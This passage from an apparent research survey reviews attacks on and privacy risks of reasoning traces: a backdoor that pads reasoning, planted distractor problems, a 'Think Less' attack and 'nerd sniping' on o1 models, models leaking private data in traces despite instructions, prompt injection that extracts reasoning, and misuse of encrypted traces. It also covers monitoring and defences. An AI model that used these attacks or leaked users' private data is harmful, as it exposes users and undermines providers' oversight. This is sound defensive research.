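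Liu and colleagues also tried the planted-problem attack on a 14-billion-parameter distilled model. It doubled the normal reasoning length in 20% of runs, compared with 94% for the backdoor. This comparison may understate how well planted problems work, because Liu and colleagues attached the planted text to math problems, while Kumar and colleagues had designed the attack for pages that a model consults.

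Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the backdoor, because it stays inactive until the trigger phrase appears. A classifier that looked only at writing style, such as sentence length and punctuation, distinguished padded traces from clean ones 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The length of the trace is a much stronger sign. Liu and colleagues recommend alerts for sudden jumps in token use, searches for phrases that tend to precede long responses, and records of where training data came from. They did not test these measures or estimate their costs. They acknowledge that a strict token limit would restrict the damage, and that cleaning up the wording of prompts could remove the trigger.

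### Too little thought

An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning. Longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1 models more resistant to several attacks, so Zaremba and colleagues tested whether an attacker could remove that protection. They started with an attack that showed the model 64 examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, then added text meant to make the model reason less. This "Think Less" attack succeeded more often than the examples alone.

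The attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and it shortened o1-mini's reasoning more. That fits the idea that the lost reasoning had been protecting the model. But Zaremba and colleagues used a single text found by human testers, and they say other wordings might work on o1-preview.

Most of the other attacks Zaremba and colleagues tried did not shorten the reasoning, and a few lengthened it. An attack therefore doesn't automatically remove the benefit of extra reasoning seen in their earlier tests. An unusually short trace is easy to detect, so a developer could flag it or run the request again. They suggest such monitoring but did not test it. Its main drawback would be false alarms, since many easy questions need very little thought.

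Attacks also succeeded more often in the longest 5% of traces than in those of median length, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that attackers could cause this on purpose. They call this attack "nerd sniping", and their automated attacker occasionally found a version of it by distracting the model.

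The correlation doesn't prove that the extra thinking did harm, because a confusing attack could both lengthen the trace and succeed more often. The later experiments with planted problems confirm that outsiders can make a model think for much longer about something irrelevant. Those experiments measured tokens and accuracy but didn't test whether a distracted model is easier to hijack. A monitor that flags only short traces would miss this kind of attack, so a developer would also need alerts for unusually long ones.

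### Private data in the trace

An agent that books restaurants and doctors' appointments may hold its user's age, address and medical history. It should give the age to the doctor but not to the restaurant. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make such distinctions in *Leaky Thoughts*, using 20 invented people, 26 facts about each and eight situations. They told the models to keep private data out of their reasoning traces and write a placeholder such as "<age>" instead.

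The models almost never followed this instruction. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used one in 5%. Between 19% and 78% of the traces contained private data. In a typical case, a model wrote that it had to provide the user's age, stated the age, and then decided not to share it. Green and colleagues read 100 traces with leaks and found that about three quarters simply repeated one fact in this way.

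Such a leak is harmless if nobody else sees the trace, but the models did not reliably keep their reasoning out of their answers. On average, 5.55% of answers contained reasoning that belonged in the trace, rising to 26.4% for one small model, s1. Green and colleagues also used a simple prompt injection to make models repeat their reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, it revealed at least one private fact that a similar attack on the model's instructions did not.

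When models reason for longer, fewer of their answers disclose private data inappropriately, but more of their traces contain it. Green and colleagues varied the reasoning length of three models between 175 and 1,050 tokens. At the longer setting, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure was 9.85 percentage points higher on average, but the share of traces with private data was also 12.35 points higher. Two of the three models also became less willing to share facts they should have shared, by 3.5 and 7.8 points. So part of the improvement in the answers comes from a general reluctance to share, not better judgement about who should know what.

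The method may have encouraged this reluctance. Green and colleagues prolonged the reasoning by inserting phrases such as "But, wait", which invite a model to reconsider its decision. A model that reasoned for just as long without these phrases might be less cautious.

Reasoning training also does not reliably make answers more private. All four reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 32B disclosed more in their answers than the chat model did, and the score of one, s1.1, fell by 27 points.

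*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that four newer model families similarly leaked protected records about other people. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the trace. Turning thinking on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked such information from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then contained a leak in either the answer or the trace. Thinking therefore improved privacy if only the answer was visible, but worsened it if the trace was visible too.

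Olmo 3 7B Think leaked protected records in up to 32% of its replies to requests that did not concern personal data.

### Keeping private data out

Telling the model not to repeat personal data is the simplest defence, but neither study found that it works. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* reports no significant reduction, for any model, in leaks that appear only in the reasoning trace.

Green and colleagues also tried using a detector based on GPT-4o-mini to replace private data with placeholders after the model had finished its trace but before it wrote the answer. Averaged over eight models, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 3 points, while the share of appropriate facts that the models disclosed fell by about 8. The s1.1 model gained 10 points on the first measure and lost 3 on the second, whereas the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 3 and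 lost 15. The answers of three models, including R1, became no more private.

This method's main benefit is a cleaner trace, which those scores don't measure. But the detector has to read everything it removes, so if another company runs it, that company receives the private data. The method also comes too late for an application that displays the trace as the model writes it, or for an agent that calls outside services while reasoning. Detectors that search for exact matches would also miss some leaks, because most of the models in the 2026 study reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records.

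Shorter traces contain less private data, but the results for longer reasoning imply that cutting the limit from 1,050 tokens to 175 would also make the answers less discreet. When reasoning was turned off, the proportion of appropriate facts that the models shared fell by almost 11 percentage points on average, and some models reasoned in the answer instead.

The most reliable protection is probably to give the agent less data. An agent that books a restaurant table doesn't need a medical history, and it can't repeat a fact it never received. But deciding in advance which facts each task requires takes work, and a user's next request to a general assistant may be unpredictable.

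### Hidden and encrypted traces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer give customers full reasoning traces as readable text. Some services show a summary instead. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that withholding the traces protects the companies' intellectual property, because competitors could use full traces for distillation. It also limits the exposure of private data and of harmful information that the answer omits.

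Hiding the trace makes longer conversations harder to support, because the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue. To avoid storing every trace, the providers encrypt the traces and send them to the customer's software, which returns them with the next request. The encryption should keep the customer from reading the traces, and a built-in check lets the provider reject any trace that someone has altered.

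Panfilov and colleagues found that encrypted traces from all three companies could still be misused. They warned the companies before publication and proposed changes to the encryption and the systems around it. Developers can reduce their risk by deleting encrypted traces from session logs before publishing the logs, because ordinary checks for passwords or personal details won't find anything in encrypted text.

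Hiding traces also makes the other problems in this section harder to notice and study. A company whose application suddenly uses ten times as many tokens can't read the trace to find out whether its users are asking harder questions or a web page contains a planted problem. It has to rely on token counts or monitoring by the provider. Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many commercial ones don't reveal their traces, so the leak rates they measured may not apply to the models that most people use.
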